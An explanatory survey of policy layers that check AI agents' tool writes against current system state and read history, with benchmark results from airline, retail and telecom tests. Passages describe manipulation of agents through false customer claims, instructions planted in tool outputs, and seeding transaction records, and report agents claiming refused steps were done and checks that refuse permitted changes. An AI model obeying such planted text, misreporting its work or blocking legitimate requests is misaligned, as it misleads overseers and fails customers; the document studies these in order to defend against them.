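# State checks and read-before-write rules for AI agents that change external systems

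## How an agent's record of a system comes to differ from the system

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools, which are functions that look up a record, edit a file, issue a refund or cancel a booking. Some calls only read, while others write, which means they change something in a database, a file system or an online service, and other people then act on the change. An agent normally reads before it writes and bases the write on what it read. But what it read stays the same in its record of the conversation while the system keeps changing. The agent can then cancel an order that has already shipped, because its record still shows the order as waiting.

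Two kinds of guard address this problem. A state fact check tests a proposed write against current facts about the system, for instance that the order has not shipped. A read-before-write rule refuses a write unless the agent has read the resource it wants to change, such as a reservation, file or database row. A stricter form, version binding, allows the write only if the resource is still at the version the agent read. How the agent's record is formed affects what these guards can catch.

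### The agent loop and the policy layer

A language model requests operations, and the application around it runs them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers, describes this process as a loop. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. The model replies with a structured request that contains a tool's name and arguments, such as a cancellation tool and an order number. The application runs the operation and sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's output. The loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same exchange, in which the application sends the tool definitions, the prompt, the call and its output back to the model.

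A tool's output reaches the model as text in its context, the running transcript the model uses to work out each step. Nothing in the loop refreshes that text. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on running several agents at once, describes the context as append-only: each step adds text to the end and leaves earlier text unchanged, partly because the model can then reuse computation it has already done on the earlier text. If an agent reads a value as v0 and someone else then changes it to v1, the agent will keep treating v0 as the value until the surrounding software triggers a new read or sends a message about the change.

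The transcript also doesn't keep the current state of the task in a separate place. Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) point out in *LedgerAgent* that the model has to pick the relevant facts out of a growing set of messages and tool outputs at every turn. An agent can retrieve the right record and still act on a wrong version of it several turns later.

A policy layer goes into the loop between the model's request and the moment the application runs it. It is software outside the model that receives each proposed tool call and allows or refuses it. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe one such layer. It intercepts the call and treats it as untrusted data. It then takes a snapshot of the authoritative state, which is what the external system itself holds now, and derives from the snapshot the facts that the rules need. The call goes through only if the rules allow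 it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write their smaller version as a function:

$$g(\text{tool name}, \text{arguments}, \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

The function calls no model and writes nothing. When it rejects a call, the tool never runs, and the model receives the reason for the rejection instead of a result. The model can then plan something else.

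Some policy layers don't look at the live system. Uddin and colleagues built one that checks proposed writes against a ledger, a structured copy of what the agent's successful reads have returned. This helps when the model has lost track of what it has read. But if what it read is out of date, so is the ledger, and the check will pass a write that checking the authoritative state would have stopped. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their ledger is limited to observed state.

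A policy layer also governs only the calls that pass through it. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the application usually sees the call only after it has finished, too late for a layer inside the application to refuse it. This matters little for a search but would be a serious gap for a tool that writes. Sankar and colleagues' guarantee likewise requires that every consequential call go through the monitor, and that the facts the monitor collects accurately reflect the system.

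### Stale observations

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, a preprint that proposes software for repairing outdated context, give a formal definition of the outdated reading. They model an agent's run as numbered steps. The context before step *j*, written $C_A^j$, consists of the prompt and all earlier actions and observations. If the action at step *i* read a resource *R*, the observation $o_i$ is whatever that read returned. Then

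$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C_A^j \;\land\; o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

An observation is stale at step *j* if it is still in the context and differs from what reading the same resource at step *j* would return. The paper's example is a web shop whose configuration file sets the minimum order for free shipping. An agent reads the file and finds 100. Someone then lowers the figure to 50 without the agent seeing the change, and the agent tells a customer that an order of 60 does not qualify.

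Under the first half of the definition, an observation no longer counts as stale once it drops out of the context. A summary or plan that the agent wrote from it may remain, though, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to repair those.

The second half of the definition compares the observation with a new read, which may differ from the authoritative state because large systems often answer reads from copies that lag behind the original. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) lists lagging copies among the reasons why the state an agent sees may differ from the state it acts on. A second read from the same lagging copy returns the same wrong value, so the observation is not stale under the definition.

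The comparison also does not measure how much a change matters. The agent's reading of an order becomes stale when a clerk adds a delivery note, just as it does when a driver takes the parcel away. If a value changes and then changes back, the old observation matches again, even though a version number on the record would have increased by two. A write can therefore be right or wrong whether or not the observation behind it is stale.

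Other people and programs cause much of the drift, but an agent's own writes also cause some. After an agent changes a record, its earlier reading of that record is out of date. Uddin and colleagues therefore never update the ledger from the output of a write, so the agent has to read again to see the new state. Zheng and colleagues mention a worse case, in which the response to a write times out after the write has taken effect, so the agent's context shows a failure even though the system has changed.

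### Order 1042

In an invented example, a shop lets a customer cancel an order only while its status is "pending". The shop's database gives each order a version token, a value that changes whenever the resource does. Here the token is a number that increases by one with each change. A customer asks an agent to cancel order 1042. No guard stops the agent in this run.

| Time | Event | Order 1042 in the shop's system | Order 1042 in the agent's context |
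| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | **Read.** The agent looks up the order | pending, version 17 | pending, version 17 |
| 10:02:00 | The warehouse ships the parcel | shipped, version 18 | pending, version 17 |
| 10:03:00 | **Decision.** The model proposes to cancel the order | shipped, version 18 | pending, version 17 |
| 10:03:01 | **Check.** The policy layer, if there is one, examines the call | shipped, version 18 | pending, version 17 |
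| 10:03:02 | **Write.** The tool sends the cancellation to the database | shipped, version 18 | pending, version 17 |
| 10:03:03 | **Effect.** The new status takes hold | cancelled, version 19 | pending, version 17, followed by a message that the cancellation succeeded |

A write's safety condition is the set of facts that must be true for the write to be acceptable. Here, the only such fact is that the order is pending, which was true from 10:00 until 10:02 and false afterward. At 10:03, the agent's reading is stale in Liu and colleagues' sense, and it is wrong about whether the order is pending.

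The longest gap in the table is the three minutes between the read and the decision, which is not unusual for an agent. Lyu and colleagues say an agent's work takes seconds to minutes, compared with milliseconds for an ordinary database transaction. During that time the agent may be reasoning, calling other tools or waiting for the customer to reply. A policy layer that reads the authoritative state at 10:03:01 accounts for changes made during the whole gap, regardless of when the agent last read it.

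The policy layer's check does not cover the check-to-write interval, the two seconds between the check and the moment the write takes effect at 10:03:03. If the parcel had shipped half a second after the check instead of at 10:02:00, the policy layer would have found a pending order and allowed the call, and the cancellation would still have applied to an order that had already shipped. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race, and Zheng and colleagues describe it as an old problem that has reappeared at the point where agents call tools. Preventing it requires a conditional write, in which the external system itself tests the condition and makes the change as one indivisible step.

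Write and effect have separate rows because they can happen at different times. In many databases they are nearly simultaneous, but in others a change takes a while to reach every copy of the data, and a read shortly after the write may not show it yet. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a post-write check that can return "true", "false" or "unknown", with "unknown" included because the new state may not be visible at once. An agent that treats the old value as proof of failure may send the same write twice.

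### Four errors

The run in the table shows one way a write can go wrong. Small changes to that run produce four different errors, and a guard that stops one can fail to stop another.

Suppose first that the agent never looks up order 1042. The customer wants to cancel order 1024, a desk, but types 1042, which is their order for a lamp. The agent passes that number directly to the cancellation tool. The lamp order belongs to the customer and is still pending, so a check of those two facts passes. The read-before-write rule guards against this error by requiring the agent to read a resource before writing to it. A lookup would have put the word "lamp" in the agent's context before the cancellation, though the agent could still have failed to notice it.

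Several sets of policies for customer-service agents contain rules of this sort. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after it has retrieved that reservation's details. *PolicyGuide* (2026) lists a rule from a simulated retail shop that requires an order to be pending and the agent to check the status before it cancels. An agent could meet either requirement without the other. Sankar and colleagues classify the two kinds of failure separately. Cancelling a flight that has already departed conflicts with the system's state, while cancelling a flight without having looked up its details conflicts with the required order of events.

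The original run, with the read at 10:00 and the shipment at 10:02, is a case of writing on an outdated reading. A plain read-before-write rule would allow the write, because the agent did read order 1042. Version binding is meant to catch this error. The agent read version 17 and the system now holds version 18, so the write fails. A state fact check against the authoritative state would also stop the write, but because the order has shipped. The two guards give different results when the change is harmless. If the clerk's delivery note, rather than a shipment, had raised the version to 18, version binding would still refuse the cancellation, but the state fact check would allow it.

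Suppose the agent reads the order again at 10:02:30 and finds that it has shipped. The customer replies that the driver has just brought the parcel back and that the website is slow to update. The agent believes this and cancels the order. Its reading is current, with version 18 in both its record and the database, so neither the read-before-write rule nor version binding blocks the cancellation. The error is writing on the basis of an unverified claim. The state fact check guards against this by taking its facts from the database and ignoring the conversation.

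Reddy and colleagues describe a test task of this kind, in which a simulated airline customer gives a false time to make a cancellation appear to fall within the rules. They argue that reminding the model of the rules would not help, because it knows the policy but has been misled about the facts. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, the claim comes from a note planted in a tool's output instead of from the user, and their policy layer does not treat such text as evidence. However, this protection covers only facts in the system's own records. An airline that refunds insured passengers who fall ill may have no record of the illness in its database, so checking the database cannot settle whether the passenger is telling the truth.

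The last error involves two readings. At 10:00 the agent reads order 1042, which is pending and contains a lamp and a box of bulbs. At 10:01 a staff member moves the lamp to a new order, 1043, to send it to a different address. At 10:02 the agent reads order 1043, which is pending and contains a lamp. It concludes that the customer ordered two lamps by mistake and cancels order 1043 as the duplicate, which leaves the customer without a lamp. Each reading was correct when the agent made it, but the two orders never contained a lamp at the same time.

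In this case, the agent makes a write based on several readings that were never all true at the same time. The guards described so far miss this if they check only the order the agent is about to change, because the agent has read order 1043, its version has not changed since, and it is pending. The outdated reading is of order 1042, which the write does not touch. At least one reading is always outdated in these cases, because if every reading still matched the system at the time of the write, they would all be true together then. The guard therefore has to check everything the decision relied on, and check it all at a single instant. It can do this by binding the write to the versions of both orders or by checking facts about both.

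Lyu and colleagues give a related case with two agents on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system that runs and manages server software. A faulty update has left three services running a bad software image. Agent A lists the services to find the ones that need repair. Agent B, whose separate job is to prepare a trial copy of one of those services, reads which image that service runs and creates the copy with the same image. Agent A then repairs the three services on its list. Both agents report success, but the trial copy still runs the bad image. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up on the good image.

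Their timeline shows why a guard on the written resource is not enough here. When B created the copy, its reading of the image was still accurate because A had not yet made the repair. When A made the repair, the three services were still as A had found them. A's list was out of date by then, but the guard would not have checked it because A was not writing to it.

### Permissive and self-enforcing tools

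The tool determines whether any of these errors shows up at the time of the call. Reddy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tool. A permissive tool runs any well-formed call. Their example is the cancellation tool for a simulated airline in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. It may check that the reservation exists, but it then sets the status to cancelled regardless of the fare rules. A self-enforcing tool rejects calls that break the rules. For example, if a shop's cancellation tool first checks whether an order is pending, it will return an error for a shipped order and change nothing.

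When a tool does not enforce the rules, they exist only in the model's instructions. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reproduces the policy text from an airline agent's prompt. The policy lists the conditions for a cancellation, adds that "the API does not check these for the agent", and makes the agent responsible for ensuring they hold before it calls the tool.

A wrong write through a permissive tool raises no error because the tool checks only the form of the call and perhaps whether the record exists. The call to cancel order 1042 passes both checks. The tool carries out the call and returns a success message, which goes into the context like any other result. The agent tells the customer that the order is cancelled, and an operator who later reads the transcript sees nothing wrong. Reddy and colleagues call such failures silent and note that rerunning the agent does not solve the problem, because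 nothing marks the run that went wrong.

The write can even erase the evidence that the agent's record was wrong. Lyu and colleagues define a blind write as one that sets a value without regard to the value it replaces. Setting an order's status to "cancelled" is a blind write, and here it overwrites the "shipped" that was there a second earlier. If the agent reads the order again to check its work, it sees "cancelled" and takes that as confirmation.

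Self-enforcing tools are common in commercial systems, though the same system can also have permissive ones. Booking.com's developer page *Cancel reservations and insurance policies v3.2* says an accommodation reservation can be cancelled only while its status is "booked", and that trying to cancel an ineligible service returns an error. Oracle's *Canceling an Order* says an order cannot be cancelled once it is shipped, fulfilled or closed. It also says staff should not cancel an order by setting its status field to "Canceled". An agent whose only tool is a cancellation function cannot do this, but an agent with a general tool for editing fields can, and would probably bypass any checks in the cancellation procedure.

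Reddy and colleagues observe that with a self-enforcing tool, a state fact check in the policy layer mostly repeats the tool's own work. The tool would reject the cancellation of order 1042, which has shipped, whether the agent relied on its old reading or on the customer's story about the driver. But the tool can check only the order, not the agent's context, so it cannot detect that the agent never looked at the lamp order, or that the agent cancelled order 1043 because it had counted a lamp twice. Both orders were pending, so the tool would have cancelled either one.

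## Checking facts about the state before a write

A state fact check compares a proposed call with rules that a permissive tool does not enforce. It is deterministic, so the same call and the same state always give the same result, however persuasive the conversation has been. A policy layer can hold many such checks. Reddy and colleagues run theirs in a fixed order and block the call at the first check it fails.

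### An airline cancellation

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, a preprint about a program that turns written policies into checks, reproduce the cancellation policy of the τ²-bench airline. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent cannot cancel and must transfer the customer to a human. Otherwise the agent may cancel if at least one of four grounds holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. As a formula:

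$$\text{allow} \iff \neg\,\text{flown} \;\land\; \big(\text{age} \le 24\,\text{h} \;\lor\; \text{airline cancelled} \;\lor\; \text{business} \;\lor\; (\text{insured} \land \text{reason covered})\big)$$

Uddin and colleagues give a full trace of one such case. A simulated customer asks to cancel reservation SI5UKW, a one-way trip from Miami to Phoenix, and says she will not accept "no". The agent reads the reservation and proposes the cancellation anyway. The check then tests the four grounds for cancellation against the record. The fare is basic economy, not business. The booking dates from 11 May, well over 24 hours before the request. The insurance field is set to "no", and the airline has not cancelled either flight. With all four grounds false, the formula returns "refuse" whether or not she has flown. The agent explains the policy and leaves the reservation unchanged, which is the correct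 outcome under the benchmark.

If the fare field had been "business" and she had not yet flown, the same call would have gone through. Insurance is harder to check because the record does not include her reason for cancelling. The check that Uddin and colleagues describe reads the insurance field but does not test the reason, so it would let an insured customer cancel for a reason the insurance does not cover.

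### Stored facts and fresh reads

Reddy and colleagues' checks read the database when the model proposes a call. The checks by Yu and colleagues and by Uddin and colleagues instead use a store that the policy layer fills from earlier tool results. In Uddin and colleagues' version, a fixed map assigns the result of each successful read its own address in the store, so the details of reservation SI5UKW are always under "reservations". With a store, the policy layer doesn't have to query the database for every write. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 3 microseconds per decision.

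The drawback is that the store can go stale along with the agent's context. For order 1042, it would still have listed the status as "pending" after the parcel shipped.

The agent's own writes can also make the store out of date. The τ²-bench airline lets customers add checked bags but not remove them. Suppose a reservation has one bag, and the store in Uddin and colleagues' design records that. The agent adds a second bag but doesn't read the reservation again, so the store still records one. The customer then changes her mind, and the agent proposes setting the number back to one. A check against the store would allow this forbidden change because the recorded number is already one, whereas a check against the database would show a reduction from two to one.

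Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how sensitive a policy layer is to errors in its stored state. In their simulated procurement projects, a user asks an agent to carry out steps, and the policy layer refuses any step that its record shows as finished, cancelled or blocked. With a correct record, the agent completed 98% of projects without a mistake. When they corrupted the record at random, success fell to 72% with an average of about 0.8 errors per project, to 41% with 1.9 and to 6% with 6.5. This measure is strict, because a project counted as a success only if every step was right. Real records also do not go stale at random. The experiment gives an idea of how much a wrong record reduces success, but it did not measure how often records are wrong.

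Uddin and colleagues' telecom results are inconclusive on that second point. Telecom is the τ²-bench domain in which the simulated customer can also change the records. With the ledger and its checks, the share of successful runs fell for all three models they report there: from 90.8% to 76.5% for Kimi K2.5, from 80.3% to 75.9% for GLM-5 and from 81.8% to 74.8% for MiniMax M2.5. Stale entries could cause such a drop, but in their classification, 98.7% of the ledger agents' telecom failures were required actions that the agent never took. The classification doesn't show why the agent omitted them, so the cause of the drop is unknown.

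### Whose statements count as facts

An agent's own statements must not count as evidence for its calls, because the agent could then pass any check by asserting whatever the check requires. Even an honest agent may misremember an earlier result or repeat a sentence that an attacker planted in a document, such as a claim that the user has approved a transfer. Yu and colleagues therefore allow only the user's own messages and fields from real tool results into their store.

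The check has to include the user's messages because they are the only source for some facts, such as which flight the customer wants and whether she agrees to the price. *PolicyGuide* offers a workable rule, which accepts facts about eligibility only when a tool result confirms them but accepts choices and consent when the user expresses them. If the user's word could also establish eligibility, a customer could satisfy the 24-hour ground just by claiming that she booked this morning.

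*PolicyGuide* tests agents against users who make false claims about their eligibility to get forbidden changes in 20 airline tasks. These users succeeded in 20.0% of trials against an agent with no guard and in 8.7% against a guarded one. The guard is a second language model that judges the conversation, so the 8.7% figure does not measure how well a deterministic check would work.

Even a check for the user's consent can allow too much if it defines consent loosely. Yu and colleagues tested their rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in the material an agent reads. One rule requires that the user asked for the change, but it checks this largely by looking for verbs such as "update" or "pay" in the user's messages, so it can establish that the user wanted some change but not which one. In one run, the user had asked for an email, and the rule allowed a calendar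 entry that came from a planted instruction. In another, the user asked the agent to delete file 11. The policy layer blocked that call, and the agent deleted file 1 instead. The second call passed because the user's message contained a "1" as a list number, which the rule matched to the file's name.

An attacker may be able to create the facts that a check takes from tool results. One of Yu and colleagues' banking rules lets the agent pay anyone who already appears in the account's transaction history. An attacker could qualify for payment by first sending the account a small amount. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this route, and AgentDojo cannot test it because its attacks edit only the free text of existing records.

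### When a check crashes or lacks a fact

A check can itself run into an error, for instance when a date is in an unexpected format. Reddy and colleagues' harness then records the error and allows the call, so that bugs in the checks don't block good writes. *PolicyGuide* also allows the call when its verifier fails.

If a check hits an error and the policy layer allows the write anyway, a permissive tool will carry out a bad write that nothing has examined, and the transcript will look normal. If the policy layer refuses the write, a bug in the check will block every cancellation until someone fixes it, but people will notice quickly. A sensible policy layer would set this separately for each tool, refusing on error for a refund or a deletion and allowing a change that staff can easily undo.

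A missing fact raises the same choice, but without a crash to draw attention to it. Yu and colleagues distinguish a forbidden rule, which blocks a call while a condition is known to hold, from a precondition, which blocks it until a condition is known to hold. For a cancellation, "refuse if the customer has flown" and "refuse unless the customer has not flown" give the same result when the record is complete. If the field is empty, the forbidden rule allows the cancellation and the precondition blocks it. Uddin and colleagues choose how to treat missing facts separately for each rule. If a rule requires explicit evidence that the ledger lacks, the check returns the call to the model for revision. For other rules, a gap in the ledger does not count as a violation.

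A missing fact can disable a rule, as happened in Yu and colleagues' AgentDojo runs. For a simulated Slack workspace, their program produced a rule against writing to recipients the user had not named. The rule checked an argument called "recipient", but several of the tools it was meant to guard had no such argument, so its condition was never true for them and it never refused their calls. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 cases, all through these tools. Yu and colleagues then substituted a broader rule that reads whatever argument names the target, and no attack succeeded. But the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, because ordinary Slack work often means posting to a channel or opening a link that the user never named.

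Rules that block too much can be just as destructive. Yu and colleagues' program drafted a rule from the retail policy's instruction to authenticate the customer first. The rule blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two lookups that perform authentication, so no customer could have got past it. The program detected the defect before the rule went into use, by testing whether a rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it.

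### Four checks on fifty airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues' workshop paper has the most detailed published test of fresh-read checks. They ran all 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench five times each, with gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model, as the agent and gpt-4.1 as the customer. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. Without checks, 78% of the observed failures were silent. They then added four checks. One tests whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation, one tests changes to baggage, one refuses any change to the number of passengers, and the fourth is a read-before-write check.

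With the checks, successful runs rose from 74 of 250 (29.6%) to 105 of 250 (42.0%). The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points. Five runs per task is a small number, but a repeat of the experiment with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same result, 30.8% without checks and 43.1% with them. Consistency improved more, with the share of tasks that the agent would get right five times out of five rising from 8.0% to 26.0%.

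The gain was mainly on tasks where the checks refused at least one action, as expected if the checks caused it. Success on those 26 tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

When gpt-5.2, a stronger model, ran with the same four checks, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The checks blocked at least one call in 43 of the 250 runs, so the stronger model was still attempting forbidden writes. This result is weaker evidence because there were only five runs per task and no replication, and the confidence interval for the improvement begins at 0.4 points. On three tasks where the checks intervened, the model did worse than without them.

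Reddy and colleagues then audited individual refusals, pooling several runs and adding a fifth candidate check, for basic-economy rules. They counted a refusal as right if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the refused write. By that standard, all 161 of the cancellation check's refusals were right. Only 2 of the baggage check's 42 refusals were right, and the other 40 blocked changes the customer was supposed to get. The basic-economy check was right in 15 of 18 refusals and the passenger-count check in all 9.

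The perfect score needs qualification. The 161 refusals come from repeated runs of the same tasks, so they cover far fewer than 161 distinct situations. The authors also wrote and tested the checks on the same 50 tasks, and they say an evaluation on unseen tasks would be a cleaner test. The standard is lenient too, since refusing a permitted write would count as correct if the reference solution didn't include that write.

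The paper attributes almost all of the gain to the cancellation check. It was the only one of the five checks whose removal lowered success, but the drop was only 2 points, compared with the 12.4 points that the set of four had gained. Removing the passenger-count check, which made no wrong refusals, raised success by 4 points. The paper reports no confidence intervals for these removals, and differences of this size could be noise, so the precision figures are a better guide to the individual checks than the removal figures.

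Task 48, in which the customer gives a false time, shows the benefit of the cancellation check. With gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 as agents, all 16 runs with the check succeeded in each configuration, while at most one run without it did.

Checks did not raise success in two control experiments. The first used eight tasks from τ²-bench's retail domain, where the tools already enforce many of the rules. With checks, success fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37, partly because a bug in one check blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. The second used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where bad calls usually return errors. A check never fired in 200 test cases, and success barely changed, from 52.5% to 51.0%.

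The retail result depends on what the experimenters count. Reddy and colleagues scored the final database. Yu and colleagues also measured the share of retail writes that broke one of eleven policy clauses. Their checks reduced that share from 30.8% to 6.9%, while task success stayed about level. Most of the refused writes lacked the customer's confirmation, which a retail tool cannot detect by testing whether an order is pending.

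### Other airline runs

Several other groups have tested checks on the same 50 airline tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared paired runs with and without checks derived from the airline policy. For Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the success rate rose from 39% to 54% with the checks, and the share of runs with a wrongful write fell from 54% to 35%. None of the remaining wrongful writes broke a rule encoded in the checks. The checks made no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which seldom attempted forbidden writes.

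The table shows the share of single runs that succeeded. The last row comes from *PolicyGuide*, which tested ToolGuard, another system that turns policy text into code checks. Each row has a different agent or set of checks, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Agent model | Without checks | With checks | 95% interval for the change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% | +4.0 to +21.2 |
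| The same, repeated | gpt-4o-mini | 30.8% | 43.1% | +4.1 to +21.3 |
| The same checks | gpt-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% | +0.4 to +20.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 39% | 54% | +4 to +26 |
| Yu and colleagues | gemma-4-26B | 39.2% | 47.6% | −1.2 to +18.0 |
| The same checks | Llama-3.3-70B | 22.8% | 46.8% | +13.2 to +35.6 |
| ToolGuard, in *PolicyGuide* | GPT 5.4 | 64.0% | 57.5% | not reported |

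Some of the benefit may come from giving the model better information rather than from refusing writes. Zhang and colleagues also tried showing the relevant state to Qwen3-235B without enforcing anything, and success reached 52%, close to the 54% with enforcement. In telehealth, a small domain of 20 tasks, Uddin and colleagues wrote no checks and only displayed the ledger to the model. Success still rose for all three models, for instance from 15.0% to 25.0% for Kimi K2.5. Enforcement also ensures that the writes it forbids will not happen, even when the model ignores what it has been shown.

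### Refusals of acceptable writes

The ToolGuard row is the only one in which success fell, and *PolicyGuide* splits that result by type of task. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks the agent has to prevent a forbidden change, and in the other 26 it has to complete a permitted one. ToolGuard's checks raised success on the forbidden-change tasks from 86.5% to 96.9%, but cut success on the permitted-change tasks by about half, from 43.3% to 21.2%.

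Yu and colleagues checked their rules for false blocks before putting them into use. They replayed recorded runs in which an agent without checks had succeeded, and counted the calls that the rules would have refused. The highest rates in the airline domain were 5 of 6 new bookings and 31 of 43 flight changes, and the highest in retail was 12 of 38 cancellations. A rule drafted for telecom would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests because it reversed the policy. It forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

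A successful run can include calls that the policy forbids, so these counts overstate the number of false blocks. Yu and colleagues gave another language model the full policy and 109 of these refusals, 43 from airline and 66 from retail. The model classified 21 of the airline calls and 36 of the retail calls as permissible. Of these 57 disagreements, 48 were about whether one "yes" can cover several writes that the agent announced together. The model accepted this, but the rules require a new "yes" for each write. The transcripts supported the rules in six of the other nine.

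That left three refusals that were plainly wrong, and the paper reports a fourth of the same kind that the judge had missed. The airline forbids changes to basic-economy flights but lets customers change the cabin, and one tool handles both. The rule tested only whether the ticket was basic economy. It read the ticket type correctly but misapplied the policy, refusing customers who wanted to keep their flights and move to a better cabin. A second set of rules, written by hand to measure violations independently, contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not expose it.

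### Rules that the records cannot settle

These checks can enforce only part of a policy. Reddy and colleagues list as a limitation that a rule must be decidable from the current state and the call's arguments. This excludes rules that need legal interpretation or human judgment, such as the one about the insured customer's reason for cancelling. Among the writes that Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules had cleared, the judge model flagged 14 under clauses those rules did not encode, including a cancellation for a reason that the insurance did not cover.

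Forcing such a rule into a check can do more harm than leaving it out. Zhang and colleagues tested this on PM-Bench, where the agent must recognise from free text when to do something it planned earlier. They had a language model make that judgment and the policy layer enforce it. For Qwen3.6-35B, success fell to 55%, compared with 63% for an agent that worked from the plain transcript. The policy layer refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were due. Success rose to 72% when the system displayed the record without enforcing anything.

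The objection does not apply to rules that can be checked against the records, and the airline results suggest that models often break those rules. In Yu and colleagues' runs without checks, 66.3% of gemma-4-26B's airline writes broke at least one of 16 encoded clauses, or 36.8% if one confirmation may cover several writes. With checks, the share was 2.6% under either reading.

### What the agent does after a refusal

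A refusal prevents one write but doesn't solve the customer's problem. In task 39 of Reddy and colleagues' experiment, gpt-4o-mini kept proposing calls that the checks rejected, and it failed all five runs. In a case Yu and colleagues describe, a customer approved a booking, but it failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking her, and the policy layer refused because the first attempt had used up the approval. Asking for another "yes" would have been enough, but the agent told the customer that it could not complete the booking and transferred her to a human.

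Agents can recover when a refusal includes what would be acceptable. In a retail task that Uddin and colleagues trace, a customer who paid for a tablet with a gift card wants the refund on his Mastercard, but the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card on file. The check refused the agent's first call with a message that listed the gift card. The customer complained but agreed, and the agent's second call went through. Reddy and colleagues point out that part of their gain may come from such messages, since they did not compare informative refusals with refusals that lacked this information.

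The message also has to arrive in time. In one version of Zhang and colleagues' procurement test, the agent learned of a refusal only on the next turn, and 70 of Qwen3.6-35B's 86 replies that contained a refused step read as though the work was done. When the notice came in the same turn, none of 89 such replies did.

The benchmark scores understate this problem, because in nearly half of the airline tasks the correct final database contains no forbidden change and the agent can succeed by declining. With Yu and colleagues' checks, Llama-3.3-70B carried out 28 writes in 250 runs, compared with 413 without checks, yet its success rate doubled. An agent that hardly ever acts would be much less useful to a real airline, where most customers presumably ask for things they are entitled to.

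### Who could change the database during these tests

Uddin and colleagues classify the τ²-bench domains by who can modify the records. In airline and retail, only the agent can. Reddy and colleagues' checks run inside the step that passes a call to its tool, and no clerk, warehouse or second agent changes the records in the meantime, so whatever the check reads is still true when the tool makes its change. This also holds for Zhang and colleagues' airline runs and Yu and colleagues' airline and retail runs. In telecom, the simulated customer can change shared records, but customer and agent take turns, so a change can make a stored fact stale without happening between a check and its write.

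These results therefore provide no evidence about race conditions. The cancellation check's 161 correct refusals show that the check encodes the rule well, but nothing else was changing the database during the tests. For the same reason, the airline and retail runs cannot show how much safer a fresh read is than a stored fact when other people are changing the records. In those domains, the two could differ only if the agent itself had changed the record.

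## Requiring that the agent has read the resource

A state fact check takes no account of what the agent has looked at, so it would let the customer who mistyped the desk's order number cancel the lamp instead. A read-before-write rule makes the agent look at the order first. The policy layer keeps a log of the agent's reads and allows a write to a resource *r* at time *t* only if the log holds an earlier successful read of *r* within a stated scope, such as the current conversation:

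$$\text{allow}(r, t) \iff \exists\, e \in \text{log}:\ \text{successful read}(e) \land \text{resource}(e) = r \land \text{time}(e) < t \land \text{in scope}(e, t)$$

The policy layer updates the log after each tool call and consults it before each write:

```
After a tool call returns:
    if the call was a read and it succeeded:
        for each resource r in the result:
            add (scope, id(r)) to the log

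Before a tool call runs:
    if the call is not a write: allow it
    for each resource r that the call would change:
        if r exists and (scope, id(r)) is not in the log:
            refuse the call: "read r first"
    allow the call
```

fornix, a code library for agent systems, contains a short version of this for files. It logs a file only if the read succeeds, and it lets the agent create a new file without reading anything. The log holds file paths and nothing about the files' contents, so a read still counts if someone has edited the file since.

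When a model requests several calls in one reply, the application may log a read before the model has seen the result. Suppose the model requests a lookup of order 1042 and its cancellation together. The application runs and logs the lookup, so the cancellation passes the check, even though the model chose to cancel before seeing the result. To prevent this, the policy layer can count a read only after the application has returned its output to the model.

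An agent refused under this rule should be able to recover easily by reading the order and trying again. Retrying doesn't help an agent that was refused because the order has already shipped, so it has to disappoint the customer.

### Past-time operators

The current state and the call's arguments are not enough to decide this rule, because it concerns what happened earlier. Sankar and colleagues write such rules with three operators over the history of events that their policy layer has recorded. Let $e_1, \dots, e_n$ be the recorded events that concern one resource, from oldest to newest. In simplified notation:

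$$\begin{aligned}
\text{PREVIOUS}(p) &\iff n \ge 1 \land p(e_n) \\
\text{ONCE}(p) &\iff \exists i:\ p(e_i) \\
\text{SINCE}(p, q) &\iff \exists i:\ q(e_i) \land \forall j > i:\ p(e_j)
\end{aligned}$$

PREVIOUS tests the latest event, and ONCE tests whether a matching event ever occurred. SINCE tests whether one condition has held continuously since an event that satisfied a second condition. The plain read-before-write rule is ONCE(read). The rule "not ONCE(modify)" lets the agent modify an order only once.

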